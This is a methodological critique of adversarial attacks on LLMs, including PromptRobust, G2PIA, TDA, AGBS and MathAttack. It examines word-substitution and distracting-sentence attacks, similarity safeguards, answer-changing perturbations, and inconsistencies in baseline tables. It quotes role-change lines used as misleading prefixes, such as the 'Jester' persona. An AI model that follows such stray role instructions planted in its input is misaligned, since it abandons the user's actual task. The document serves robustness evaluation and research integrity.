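Yoo and colleagues then varied the limit from zero to 20,000 calls per Yelp review. Ranking the words first did well with few calls, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. At the lowest limits, even random order did better than ranking by deletion, which uses one call per word before it changes anything. On much shorter texts, where one sentence had to follow from another, ranking often wasn't worth the initial calls. The best attack therefore depended on both the budget and the length of the text, which a table with one success rate per method would not have shown.

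*BufferSearch* (2023) reports results for a newer search method both without a query limit and with a fixed number of queries in which each attack has to succeed. On BERT, the new method successfully altered more texts than the other methods at every limit plotted. This is stronger evidence than a lead at a single limit, which might have happened to favor the new method.

G2PIA as published would be a single point on a plot like this, because it sends the victim one finished text per question, while TextFooler would be a curve. To get a curve for G2PIA, Zhang and colleagues would need to generate several sentences per question with the helper, test them on the victim and record the success rate after each one. A second plot against total tokens used would also include the tokens GPT-4 Turbo used to write those sentences.

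## Do the attacks change the same thing, and does the right answer stay the same?

PromptRobust's attacks alter the instruction and leave the questions unchanged, while G2PIA, TDA and AGBS change the question or add to it. A clumsy synonym in an instruction often has no effect on the right answers, but changing a single word in a math problem can change its answer. If the right answer changes and the answer key doesn't, a victim model that solves the new problem correctly will be marked wrong, and the attack will appear to have succeeded.

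### What each attack may touch

Suppose P is an instruction, x is a question and y is the reference answer. An attack makes a change d, which has to come from a set of allowed changes. In notation close to that of Zhu and colleagues, the two kinds of attack have these goals:

Instruction attack: choose one d that maximizes the sum of L(f(P + d, x), y) over all the questions

Question attack: for each question, choose a d that maximizes L(f(P, x + d), y)

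Here f is the victim model, and L is the loss, a number that gets larger as the model's reply gets worse.

The cobbler problem from the G2PIA paper, whose right answer is 105 pairs of shoes, shows what each attack may change. The two synonym examples in the table are invented, and the others come from the papers.

| Attack | What it may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust | the instruction | "calculate the sum to the following problem" |
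| G2PIA | adds a sentence to the question | "Cobbler obviates the need to go to the office on Friday" |
| TDA, synonyms | the question's first subject, verb and object | "A shoemaker can repair 3 couples of shoes" |
| TDA, misleading sentences | adds text before the question | "You are a Jester, a fun-loving and humorous AI" |
| AGBS | verbs and plural nouns in the question | "works" becomes "labors" |

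The Jester line is placed before the question, but it is an instruction about how the model should behave, so this TDA variant can work like an instruction attack.

### BertAttack on an instruction and on a question

BertAttack replaces words in any text with candidates from BERT, but its results on instructions and questions measure different things. An attack on questions can choose a different change for each question, while an attack on the instruction uses one change for all of them. Suppose each of 100 questions has a replacement that misleads the model, but no single change to the instruction misleads it on more than 40. The question attack could then reach 100%, and the instruction attack at most 40%.

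The instruction attack also has less text to change. PromptRobust's example about a mathematics instructor has 13 words, compared with 56 in the hotel problem.

An altered instruction can make it unclear what sort of reply the model should give, which an altered question rarely does. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered sentiment questions from a set called AdvGLUE. Its accuracy was 63.51% with the clean instruction and 0% with the one altered by BertAttack. Guessing between positive and negative would have given about 50%, so the model was probably reversing the labels or giving replies that matched neither. In another test, a model asked for a sentiment label replied "None of the above choices".

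Solved examples protect against this because they show the model what the task is. Without examples, Zhu and colleagues' attacks lowered performance on Math by an average of 33% or 39%, depending on the style of instruction. With three examples in the prompt, the drops were 16% and 17%. On SQuAD 2.0, the examples reduced the drops from 16% and 20% to 6% and 7%.

The better target depends on what the test is for. Zhu and colleagues point out that some requests, such as "Write a story about a fox", have no separate question to attack. Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue in *MathAttack* that altering the problem itself tests a model's mathematical ability more directly.

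Their attack uses BertAttack on word problems, so it can be roughly compared with PromptRobust. Its 41.15% success rate against ChatGPT on GSM8K is close to BertAttack's average drop of 42% on PromptRobust's Math questions. But the figures come from different targets, datasets and models, so we can't use them to judge whether BertAttack works better on instructions or on questions.

### How a change can alter the right answer

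Both formulas above keep y fixed, which is valid only if the reference answer is still right after the change. Neither formula includes a check for this. The table shows how changing one word could make the reference answer wrong in each dataset. All four examples are invented changes to items that appeared earlier.

| Dataset | Change | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
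| SQuAD 2.0 | "In what country is Normandy located?" becomes "In what country is Normandy taught?" | France | no answer |
| DeepMind Mathematics | solve the two equations "for c" instead of "for r" | 4 | −37 |
| MATH | Tom's three yellow marbles are "similar" instead of "identical" | 7 | 15 |
| MathQA | four more workers "replace" the first six instead of joining them | 3 days | 7.5 days |

In the SQuAD 2.0 example, the paragraph gives Normandy's location but not where anyone teaches it, so the question becomes unanswerable. Tom can tell apart marbles that are only similar, so he has six different marbles and 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 possible pairs. In the last row, four workers instead of ten must do the remaining 30 worker-days of work.

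Under the old answer key, a model that accounts for the word "replace" and answers 7.5 days is marked wrong, while one that ignores the word and answers 3 is marked right. Changes like these can therefore make a model that responds correctly to the new wording look less robust than one that ignores it.

SQuAD 2.0 offers attackers another target, the paragraph. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, leave the question alone and replace words in the passage. They want to find a passage C′ for which the model's answer to question q differs from its original answer a:

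f(q, C) = a, but f(q, C′) ≠ a

Li and colleagues choose which words to replace partly by deleting each one in turn, as in the word search described earlier. For the question about where Normandy is, deleting "France" would probably have the largest effect. If BERT then filled the gap with "Italy", a model that answered "Italy" would be reading the new passage correctly. The replacements are intended to be synonyms that preserve the meaning, but the formula doesn't rule this case out.

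### Added sentences and new numbers

G2PIA keeps the original wording, but the sentence it adds can still change the problem. For the hotel problem, its helper model might receive the words "Isabelle", "prepares" and "tub" and the random number 25. If the helper model writes "Isabelle has prepared tubs here for 25 years", the answer is still 400 ml. If it writes "Isabelle also prepares 25 tubs for visitors", the answer may become 650 ml.

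In the G2PIA paper, Zhang and colleagues made six versions of one problem, with the sentence about the cobbler and the office in five different places. The replies were 104, 96, 96, 92, 88 and 96. They counted all six as successful attacks because the right answer is 105.

However, 96 is the number of pairs the cobbler mends from Monday to Thursday, at three an hour for four eight-hour days. A model would give that answer if it took the new sentence to mean that he has Friday off. Zhang and colleagues reply that cobblers work in the street or in their own shops, so this one could stay away from an office and still mend shoes on Friday morning. They conclude that the sentence is noise and that a robust model would ignore it.

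Their reading is reasonable, since the problem still says that he works on Friday. But the sentence is odd enough that some people might also answer 96. Giving the altered problem to people who haven't seen the original would show whether they do. The other three replies don't fit either reading and look like ordinary mistakes. The added sentence also contains no number, although the method calls for one, so the example doesn't show what happens when that sentence introduces a new quantity.

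Invalid questions can change a success rate considerably. Suppose a model answers 216 questions correctly before an attack and is marked wrong on 108 of them afterward, for an ASR of 50%. Reviewers then find that the attack changed the right answer to 45 of the 216, including 40 of the 108 marked wrong. If those 40 count as failed attacks, the ASR is 68 ÷ 216, or 31%. If the reviewers remove all 45 invalid questions, it is 68 ÷ 171, or 40%. Researchers need to report which rule they used.

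### What the safeguards check

Most of these attacks limit how much the text may change, usually by comparing embeddings of the original and altered versions. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Programs compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table compares the safeguards.

| Attack | Automatic limit | Human check |
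|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust, TextFooler | at least 0.60 for each word and 0.84 for the instruction | sample of 100 altered instructions |
| PromptRobust, BertAttack | at least 0.80 for the instruction | same sample |
| G2PIA | 0.45 to 0.55 between the added sentence and the question | none reported |
| TDA, synonyms | none after the synonyms are chosen | none reported |
| AGBS | steers toward 0.80 between the old and new question | none reported |
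| MathAttack | names, numbers, times and places can't change | every altered question |

In PromptRobust's human check, five evaluators judged whether altered instructions kept the meaning of the originals. Zhu and colleagues report that at least 85% of the altered instructions were acceptable. In one place they describe this as 85% of the evaluators agreeing, but the closest possible shares with five people are 80% and 100%, so the figure must be an average over many judgments. Zhu and colleagues left out CheckList and StressTest because those attacks only add text at the end.

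The evaluators seem to have been fairly lenient. They accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with", but rejected "pause between" positive and negative where the original said "choose between".

Zhu and colleagues also recalculated their results without the instructions the evaluators had rejected. On Math, TextFooler's average drop went from 49% to 45% and BertAttack's from 42% to 39%. On SQuAD 2.0, TextFooler's went from 25% to 23% and BertAttack's from 31% to 30%. Bad instructions therefore explain little of the effect on these two datasets, at least by the evaluators' standard. But the benchmark has 4,788 altered instructions, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they used judgments on a sample of 100 to filter the rest.

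G2PIA's similarity check compares the original question with the added sentence rather than with the finished question, so it can't show whether the addition changed the answer. A second check requires the new verb and object to be close in meaning to the old ones, which keeps the sentence on topic and makes it more likely to concern the activity the problem asks about.

For TDA's synonym variant, Zhang and colleagues write that replacing words with synonyms satisfies the meaning constraint implicitly. They take the synonyms from WordNet, which groups words by sense. It groups "run" with "operate" in one sense and "escape" in another, but neither can replace "run" when Isabelle runs a bath. A program has to pick the right sense to find a synonym that keeps the meaning, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe a step that does this.

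For AGBS, a similarity of 0.80 to the original is a target and not just a minimum, since the program moves to riskier words when the text is too similar. Zhang and colleagues write that a text above or below the threshold is invalid, but the steps they list never reject such a text or go back to replace a word that made it too different from the original.

The candidate words may be far from the original meaning. The first version of the AGBS paper sets the list length at 13,000 words, starts in the middle and moves 50 places at a time. If the program uses the whole list, it starts at the 6,500th most likely word and can move at most 400 places over the hotel problem's eight clauses. The paper is also inconsistent about which way to move when the text has drifted too far. The formula moves toward likelier words, but the program listing has the opposite sign. This may be a slip, because a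 comment in the listing agrees with the formula.

Zhang and colleagues chose a target of 0.80 because it gave higher success rates than 0.30 (90.91% versus 54.55% against GPT-4 on GSM8K). This is surprising, because a lower target should allow larger changes, and they don't explain it. The success rates also don't show whether the right answers stayed the same at 0.80.

### Protecting the logic of a problem

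MathAttack is the only one of these attacks built around the answer to a math problem. Zhou and colleagues add a condition to the usual goal:

Choose the x′ most similar to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x) and L(x′) = L(x)

In this formula, L is the mathematical logic of the problem, not the loss. To protect that logic, a program freezes the people, quantities, times and places in the problem, so BertAttack can replace only the other words. Zhou and colleagues chose word replacement because they thought misspellings could distort a word's meaning and added sentences tended to disrupt the logic. By that reasoning, G2PIA's added sentences are more likely to disrupt the logic than word replacement is.

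One of their examples asks how many students in a class of 50 like video games. Ten like to bake, five like basketball, and the rest like either video games or music. Twice as many like music as basketball, which leaves 25 who like video games. The attack replaced "A class of 50 students" with "A group of 50 students", and ChatGPT's answer changed from 25 to 40. The correct answer is still 25, so this is a real failure by the model.

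Freezing names and numbers still allows "gives" to become "receives", or "more" to become "fewer", and either change could reverse a calculation. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked every altered problem by hand and counted those with changed logic as failed attacks. They don't report how many they found, so it's unclear how well the automatic protection works.

Their check was manageable partly because they used only simple problems, 307 from GSM8K and 150 from another set, MultiArith. Checking competition problems would take more time and skill. Still, most teams could read 300 altered questions.

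### What similarity scores miss

Similarity scores work well for judging whether two texts are about the same thing. "Tom gave Ann 3 apples" and "Tom received 3 apples from Ann" have the same topic and almost the same words, but they describe opposite transfers. "Identical" and "similar" are also close in meaning, and the choice between them usually doesn't matter, but the calculation in Tom's marble problem depends on it.

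Cosine similarity can miss a small change in a long text. If it is calculated from word counts, changing one word in a text of n different words gives a similarity of (n − 1) ÷ n. That is 0.90 for a 10-word question, 0.98 for a 56-word text, and 0.99 for a SQuAD 2.0 question together with its paragraph, about 130 words in all. Modern embeddings are more sophisticated than word counts, but a single word still tends to have less influence on a longer text.

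The thresholds in the table above also apply to scores from different programs. PromptRobust uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, while G2PIA and AGBS use BERT. Each program has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.80 with one may allow much larger changes than the same threshold with the other.

### What human reviewers found

Researchers documented this problem before anyone attacked chat models this way. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two synonym attacks, including TextFooler. They asked people to judge whether the altered texts kept their meaning and used software to look for new grammatical errors. The attacks often changed the meaning, and 38% of the altered texts had new grammatical errors.

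Morris and colleagues used the human judgments to set stricter limits for TextFooler. The minimum similarity rose to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. PromptRobust's limits for the same attack, 0.60 and 0.84, are much looser. Morris and colleagues studied classifiers, so their thresholds may not apply directly to chat models, but their result shows how much an attack's success can depend on its limits.

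In *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE, 2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to a set of language tasks and had people review the results. They removed the roughly 90% of altered examples that either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators as well, and kept the rest as a benchmark.

This seems to conflict with PromptRobust's 85% acceptance rate, but the reviewers were given different tasks. PromptRobust's evaluators compared two instructions side by side. Attacks that alter the question need a stricter test, which checks whether someone who sees only the altered question still gives the original answer.

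In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed 279 of the hardest MATH problems and wrote new reference answers for them. The original method of solution still works in one version of each problem but fails in the other, where a model that repeats a familiar solution gets the wrong answer. Because the answer key changes along with the problem, a correct solution never counts as a successful attack.

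Some edits in *Brittlebench* (2026) are more likely than others to change the right answer. Extra spaces can hardly change the answer to a math problem, but a paraphrase written by GPT-4o could, so it is more important for a person to check the paraphrased questions.

### Are misleading additions a fair test?

Defenders of G2PIA and TDA can reply that real questions often come with irrelevant or misleading text. A customer may mention details unrelated to their request, and a web page may contain sentences planted to confuse a model. Someone solving the cobbler problem has to decide which facts matter, and it is fair to expect the same of a model.

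In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school math problems. They varied whether the sentence stayed on topic, whether it shared a name with the problem and how large its number was. The models they tested did much worse with the extra sentence, though telling them to ignore irrelevant information helped.

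In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in newer reasoning models. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, though it can't plausibly change the correct answer to a math problem unrelated to cats.

G2PIA's additions are harder to interpret because they stay close to the question. On GSM8K, its attack success rate against ChatGPT-3.5 rose from 25.82% to 46.35% when the similarity target increased from 0.1 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may filter out distant text as noise, but a sentence closer to the question is also more likely to change the problem. Both may contribute, and only checking whether the right answers changed would show how much each does.

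If people still give the original answers to the altered questions, G2PIA's results support the claim that adding a related sentence distracts a particular model into answering wrongly at a particular rate. They don't show that G2PIA is better than TextFooler at rewording a question without changing its meaning, because G2PIA doesn't reword the question. It would be fairer to compare G2PIA with another attack that adds one sentence to each question.

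In one of TDA's published examples, the model answered 501 when the misleading Jester line was placed before the cobbler problem. With a line about demons with no limits, it answered "None", which Zhang and colleagues also counted as a successful attack. Both answers are errors, since the right answer was still 105. But a model told to be a jester may give a silly number because it is playing the part, which would show that it follows stray instructions, not that it misunderstood the arithmetic.

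## What happens to baseline figures as they are copied from paper to paper?

The same six older attacks appear in the comparison tables for G2PIA, TDA, AGBS and AGLS. On SQuAD 2.0, their attacked accuracies are the same in every table, but their clean accuracies and success rates sometimes differ. On Math, every figure changes between the G2PIA and TDA papers, and StressTest goes from the weakest of the six attacks to the second strongest.

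The table traces the six attacks through the four papers. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | SQuAD 2.0 attacked accuracy, all four | SQuAD 2.0 ASR, TDA | SQuAD 2.0 ASR, other three | Math attacked accuracy, G2PIA | Math attacked accuracy, later three | Math ASR, G2PIA | Math ASR, later three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 24.67 | 65.33 | 65.33 | 14.82 | 44.82 | 33.46 | 38.01 |
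| DeepWordBug | 65.68 | 7.70 | 6.72 | 18.36 | 48.36 | 16.83 | 33.11 |
| TextFooler | 15.60 | 78.08 | 78.59 | 16.80 | 46.80 | 26.02 | 35.27 |
| TextBugger | 60.14 | 16.08 | 16.08 | 17.75 | 47.75 | 18.31 | 33.96 |
| StressTest | 70.66 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 19.59 | 39.59 | 8.15 | 45.24 |
| CheckList | 68.81 | 3.30 | 3.64 | 16.90 | 36.90 | 23.41 | 48.96 |

Clean accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 varies by attack in the G2PIA and AGBS papers, from 70.41% to 72.87%, but is 71.16% for all six attacks in the TDA and AGLS papers. On Math, it ranges from 21.33% to 22.27% in the G2PIA paper but is 72.30% for all six attacks in the TDA paper and later ones. The AGBS table therefore combines G2PIA's SQuAD 2.0 figures with TDA's Math figures.

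### Are the first figures in PromptRobust?

In the G2PIA paper, the earliest of the four, Zhang and colleagues link their figures for older attacks to PromptBench. But the PromptBench paper, by Zhu and colleagues, has no table that shows one attack on one dataset against ChatGPT alone. Its tables average each attack's results over several models, or each model's results over several attacks or datasets. The project's online *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* has the same averages, so a reader can't find BertAttack's 65.33% in either place.

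The clean accuracies that the G2PIA paper lists for older attacks could have come from PromptRobust. They are about 72% on SQuAD 2.0 and 22% on Math, while ChatGPT's averages in PromptRobust are 68.35 and 13.14. Both figures are within about one standard deviation of those averages. PromptRobust attacked only the three best of every ten instructions, so the clean scores in its attack experiments should be above average.

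The success rates on Math match PromptRobust less closely. ChatGPT's average PDR on Math was 33% over seven attacks in PromptRobust, while the six ASRs in the G2PIA paper average 21%. For all seven to average 33%, the seventh attack, semantic rewrites, would need a PDR of 105%, which is impossible. The six figures are therefore unlikely to be plain averages of all of ChatGPT's Math results in PromptRobust. They could come from some of those results, such as the ones for instructions without solved examples.

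More detailed results exist for at least one model. The file *vicuna_zeroshot*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists accuracies for individual instructions. On a grammar test, for example, one wording scores 69.00% and another 50.10%. It isn't clear who posted the file, but Zhu and colleagues planned a Hugging Face website for browsing their altered instructions by model, dataset and attack. A similar file for ChatGPT might contain the figures that the G2PIA paper uses.

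Some later baselines can't come from PromptRobust, because its 13 datasets don't include GSM8K or SVAMP. The TDA paper has results for the older attacks on GSM8K, and the AGBS paper has results for four of them on SVAMP. In the AGBS paper, Zhang and colleagues credit the older attacks' success rates to PromptBench without making an exception for SVAMP.

### One clean accuracy for every attack

The shared 71.16% on SQuAD 2.0 was originally BertAttack's clean accuracy in the G2PIA paper. In that paper, TextFooler's attacked accuracy of 15.60% goes with a clean accuracy of 72.87%, so pairing it with 71.16% gives a success rate that may not describe any single experiment. Using one clean accuracy for every attack makes sense if they all start from the same questions and instructions, because the model's score before an attack doesn't depend on which attack follows.

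In the TDA paper, Zhang and colleagues recalculated most of the success rates to fit the shared clean accuracy. TextFooler's went from 78.59% to 78.08%, for example, and DeepWordBug's from 6.72% to 7.70%. TextBugger's stayed at 16.08%, although the new accuracies give 15.49%.

In the AGLS paper, Zhang and colleagues use the shared 71.16% again but go back to the success rates from the G2PIA paper. As a result, eight of the ten SQuAD 2.0 success rates in the AGLS comparison don't follow from the accuracies beside them. Only those for BertAttack and BeamAttack do. For the other older attacks, the difference is about one point or less. The three newer attacks look like this:

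| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Printed ASR | Calculated ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2PIA | 71.16% | 14.00% | 79.50% | 80.33% |
| TDA | 71.16% | 14.91% | 83.02% | 79.05% |
| AGLS | 71.16% | 12.48% | 83.09% | 82.46% |

With the calculated rates, G2PIA moves ahead of TDA, and AGLS's lead over the runner-up grows from 0.07 to 2.13 points. Correcting the arithmetic alone would favor AGLS here, but TDA's row has another problem, covered below.

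For SVAMP, the AGBS table similarly repeats the attacked accuracy and 20.28% ASR of TDA's misleading-sentence variant but changes its clean accuracy from 81.37% to 88.00%. With the higher clean accuracy, the ASR would be 26.28%. TextBugger's accuracies in the same column give an ASR of 31.00%, but the printed ASR is 20.77%. Both corrected ASRs are still far below AGBS's 62.13%.

### Why StressTest moved up on Math

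Clean accuracy on Math is about 50 points higher in the TDA paper than in the G2PIA paper. Accuracy under attack is exactly 30 points higher for BertAttack (44.82% versus 14.82%), DeepWordBug, TextFooler and TextBugger, and exactly 20 points higher for StressTest (39.59% versus 19.59%) and CheckList.

If the two sets of results were unrelated, the digits after the decimal point would match about one time in 100 for each attack, and about one time in a trillion for all six. The two columns are therefore related, but the tables don't show how. A different model or dataset could explain the higher accuracies, but not the matching decimals.

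Zhang and colleagues don't explain the change when they describe the TDA experiments, and they cite the same MATH dataset as in the G2PIA paper. The version of the TDA paper in the proceedings of the 2024 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence has the same comparison table, and its description of the experiments doesn't explain the change either. The AGBS and AGLS papers use the new Math figures without mentioning the old ones.

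The ranking changed only because attacked accuracy rose less for StressTest and CheckList than for the other four attacks. StressTest's absolute drop grew from 1.74 points to 32.71, which raised its ASR from 8.15% to 45.24%. If its attacked accuracy had risen by 30 points, as it did for the other four, its ASR would be 31.41%, still the lowest of the six. CheckList's ASR would be 35.13% instead of 48.96%, and all six attacks would be in the same order as in the G2PIA paper.

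The new figures make the older attacks look stronger and so harder for a new attack to beat. On Math, the best result among the older attacks rises from 33.46% (BertAttack) to 48.96% (CheckList). TDA's misleading-sentence variant, at 53.82%, leads CheckList by 4.86 points. If all six accuracies under attack had risen by 30 points, the best older attack would have been BertAttack at 38.01%, and TDA's lead would have been 15.81 points.

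But the change matters to anyone who uses the table to learn about the older attacks. The TDA figures suggest adding "and true is true" to a prompt removes almost half of a model's accuracy on Math, while the G2PIA figures suggest less than a tenth.

G2PIA's own result on Math also changed, but not by a round number. In the AGBS paper, its clean accuracy rises from 21.33% to 72.30%, and its attacked accuracy rises by 40.61 points, from 11.76% to 52.37%. Its ASR falls from 44.87% to 27.57%, which moves it from first place in its own paper to last in the AGBS comparison.

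Neither 52.37% nor 27.57% appears in the main results of the G2PIA or TDA papers. A reader might look in TDA because the captions of its main results call the method "G2PIA", but the closest match there on Math is an ASR of 27.59% against GPT-4. AGBS would still rank first on Math if the original 44.87% were restored.

### Which variant of TDA?

The TDA paper has separate results for synonyms and misleading sentences, but the AGBS and AGLS tables each have only one TDA row, which takes its figures from both.

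| Result | SQuAD 2.0 attacked accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 ASR | Math attacked accuracy | Math ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDA paper, synonyms | 14.91% | 79.05% | 13.39% | 81.48% |
| TDA paper, misleading sentences | 12.08% | 83.02% | 33.39% | 53.82% |
| TDA row in the AGBS and AGLS papers | 14.91% | 83.02% | 33.39% | 53.82% |

On SQuAD 2.0, the row combines the attacked accuracy of the synonym variant with the ASR of the misleading-sentence variant. On Math, both figures come from the misleading-sentence variant, the weaker of the two on that test. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the choice in either paper.

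Using the same variant on both tests would change the comparison. AGLS would beat the synonym variant on SQuAD 2.0 but trail it by 20.87 points on Math. It would beat the misleading-sentence variant by 6.79 points on Math. On SQuAD 2.0, it would lead that variant by 0.07 points using the printed ASR or trail it by 0.56 points using the calculated one. If the calculated ASR is right, AGLS beats each variant on only one test.

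Showing only one variant can be reasonable, for example to save space or to match the kind of change the new attack makes. AGLS replaces words, so the synonym variant would have been the closer match. But a claim to beat every earlier method has to hold against the best variant on each test.

### Three checks for a results table

A reader can find most of these problems with a calculator. The quickest check is to recalculate the ASR from the two accuracies and compare it with the printed one. Small differences may come from rounding. If both accuracies have two decimal places, rounding them can change the ASR by at most 1 ÷ clean accuracy, in percentage points, which is 0.05 points at a clean accuracy of 20% and less at higher ones.

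The G2PIA paper prints an ASR of 33.46% for BertAttack on Math, which matches the 33.45% calculated from the reported accuracies to within rounding. For TextFooler, it prints 26.02%, but the accuracies give 22.62%. The lower figure would move TextFooler from second to third among the older attacks, behind CheckList. It would also put TextFooler below G2PIA's own result against gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which is 25.04% when calculated from the accuracies and ranks third if TextFooler's printed figure is used.

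A mismatch doesn't show which of the three figures is wrong. For AGLS on SQuAD 2.0, the printed ASR of 83.09% would be right if the attacked accuracy were 12.03% instead of 12.48%, or if the clean accuracy were 73.80% instead of 71.16%.

Comparing rows can show which figure is wrong. In the AGLS paper's main results, Llama 3.1-70B's accuracy on Math QA falls from 13.67% to 11.67%, with an ASR of 17.12%, but those accuracies give an ASR of 14.63%. The supplement has the same clean accuracy and ASR but an attacked accuracy of 11.33%, which does give 17.12%. The 11.67% is therefore the figure most likely to be wrong.

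It also helps to look for identical results under different labels. In the AGBS paper, three of the twelve models have exactly the same clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and ASR on SVAMP as on SQuAD, although SVAMP tests arithmetic and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy falls from 14.38% to 9.70% on both. Chance is unlikely to explain three such matches.

One of the three is labeled Llama 3.1-13B, a size that Meta didn't release. The AGLS paper gives the same SQuAD result, an ASR of 42.86%, for Llama 3.1-70B, but its supplement has a second SQuAD result for that model, with an ASR of 11.40%.

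**Testing the sample size** means checking whether a percentage is possible for the stated number of questions. If each question counts once and is either right or wrong, then:

number of correct answers = accuracy × number of questions

Multiplying a reported percentage by the number of questions has to give a whole number, apart from rounding. Llama 3.1-70B's 13.67% on Math QA fits 300 questions (41 of 300) but not the 1,000 stated in the AGLS paper, which would give 136.7.

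For the nine models and four datasets that appear in the main results of both the AGBS and AGLS papers, all 144 figures are identical, including average times to a hundredth of a second. But the stated sample sizes differ, and Zhang and colleagues describe a smaller version of BERT in the revision.

| Result | Out of 300 | Out of 1,000 | A size that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B on GSM8K, 47.50% | 142.5 | 475 | 40 (19 correct) |
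| Llama 3.1-8B on Math QA, 8.67% | 26 | 86.7 | 300 (26 correct) |
| GPT-4o on SQuAD, 54.52% | 163.56 | 545.2 | 299 (163 correct) |

Neither stated size fits all three results. The sizes of 40 and 300 match the patterns described earlier for GSM8K and Math QA. On SQuAD, 15 of the 18 accuracies in the AGLS paper's main results correspond to a whole number of questions out of 299. Only about 3% of two-decimal percentages would do so by chance, so 299 is probably the real size of most of those samples.

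The sample size can also help identify which dataset the duplicate rows in the AGBS paper came from. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracies of 14.38% and 9.70% correspond to 43 and 29 correct answers out of 299, which fits SQuAD. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, has accuracies of 14.33% and 6.00%, or 43 and 18 correct answers out of 300, which fits most of the other SVAMP results.

This check assumes the accuracies are simple proportions, so it doesn't work for scores that give partial credit, such as PromptRobust's F1 on SQuAD 2.0, or for averages over several runs. BertAttack's clean accuracy of 22.27% on Math isn't possible for either 160 or 300 questions, but it could be an average over several instructions. A percentage that fails the check may still be correct, so it's worth asking the authors how they calculated it.

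Psychologists use the same idea to check averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) applied it to 71 psychology articles and found that about half contained at least one average that was impossible for the stated sample size.

### Weak baselines elsewhere in machine learning

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, shows how long a weak baseline can stay in use. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019), by Steffen Rendle and colleagues, examined MovieLens 10M, a widely used set of film ratings. For about five years, researchers had compared new methods with poor results for older ones. When Rendle and colleagues carefully set up one of the older methods, it beat every newer method's published result.

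Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found a similar problem in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* They tried to reproduce 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simpler methods could often beat six of those seven.

None of the three checks above would have caught these weak baselines, because a badly tuned method can still have a success rate that follows from its accuracies, rows that agree with one another, and percentages that fit the sample. Finding the weakness required rerunning the older methods with better settings.

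## Is the reported lead larger than chance?

An attack tested on 300 questions would get a somewhat different success rate on another 300. Several leads in these papers are small enough that a new sample could reverse them.

### Counting the questions behind an ASR

The attack success rate (ASR) is calculated only over questions the victim model answered correctly before the attack. In the G2PIA paper, clean accuracy on Math is 21.33%, so the ASR of 44.87% is based on only 64 of the 300 questions.

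The standard error measures how much a rate like this typically varies from sample to sample:

standard error = √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ originally correct questions)

For G2PIA on Math, the standard error is √(0.4487 × 0.5513 ÷ 64), or 6.2 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, or 33% to 57%. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rate for the full set of questions. BertAttack's 33.46%, the best result among the older attacks, is just inside G2PIA's interval.

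But BertAttack's rate is an estimate too, so it is better to calculate an interval for the lead itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for two scores from separate samples:

standard error of the lead = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

If BertAttack's rate was also measured on 64 questions, the interval for G2PIA's 11.41-point lead is −5 to 28. A negative lead would mean that BertAttack was stronger.

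The table applies this formula to other published leads, using the rates as printed and assuming 300 questions per attack. Some of the printed rates don't follow from the accuracies beside them.

| Lead | Test | Points | Originally correct questions per attack | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2PIA over TextFooler | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.91 | 205 and 219 | −7 to 9 |
| TDA (misleading sentences) over TextFooler | SQuAD 2.0 | 4.94 | 213 | −3 to 12 |
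| TDA (synonyms) over CheckList | Math | 32.52 | 217 | 24 to 41 |
| AGBS over TDA | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.07 | 213 | −7 to 7 |
| AGBS over TDA | Math | 6.79 | 217 | −3 to 16 |
| AGBS over TextFooler | SVAMP | 11.70 | 264 | 3 to 20 |

AGBS's lead on SQuAD 2.0 is smaller than the difference a single question would make. With 213 originally correct questions, each one accounts for 0.47 points, so two attacks tested on the same 213 would either tie or differ by at least that much. Even with the 1,000 questions stated in the AGLS revision, one question would account for 0.14 points, twice the lead.

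If AGLS was tested on 1,000 Math questions and TDA on 300, the interval for AGLS's lead over TDA would narrow to about −1 to 14.

Only two of the six intervals exclude zero. In those two cases, chance alone can't explain the reported lead, but a difference in the experiments still could. For example, AGBS's result on SVAMP may come from GPT-4o rather than GPT-3.5-turbo, and testing more questions would not fix that.

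### Very small samples and partial credit

The formula above works badly when there are few questions or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. In the AGBS paper, the accuracy of Phi-3.5 on Math QA falls from 1.00% to 0.00%, for an ASR of 100%. The model answered three of 300 questions correctly before the attack and none after it. The formula gives a standard error of zero, even though three questions are too few to estimate the ASR precisely.

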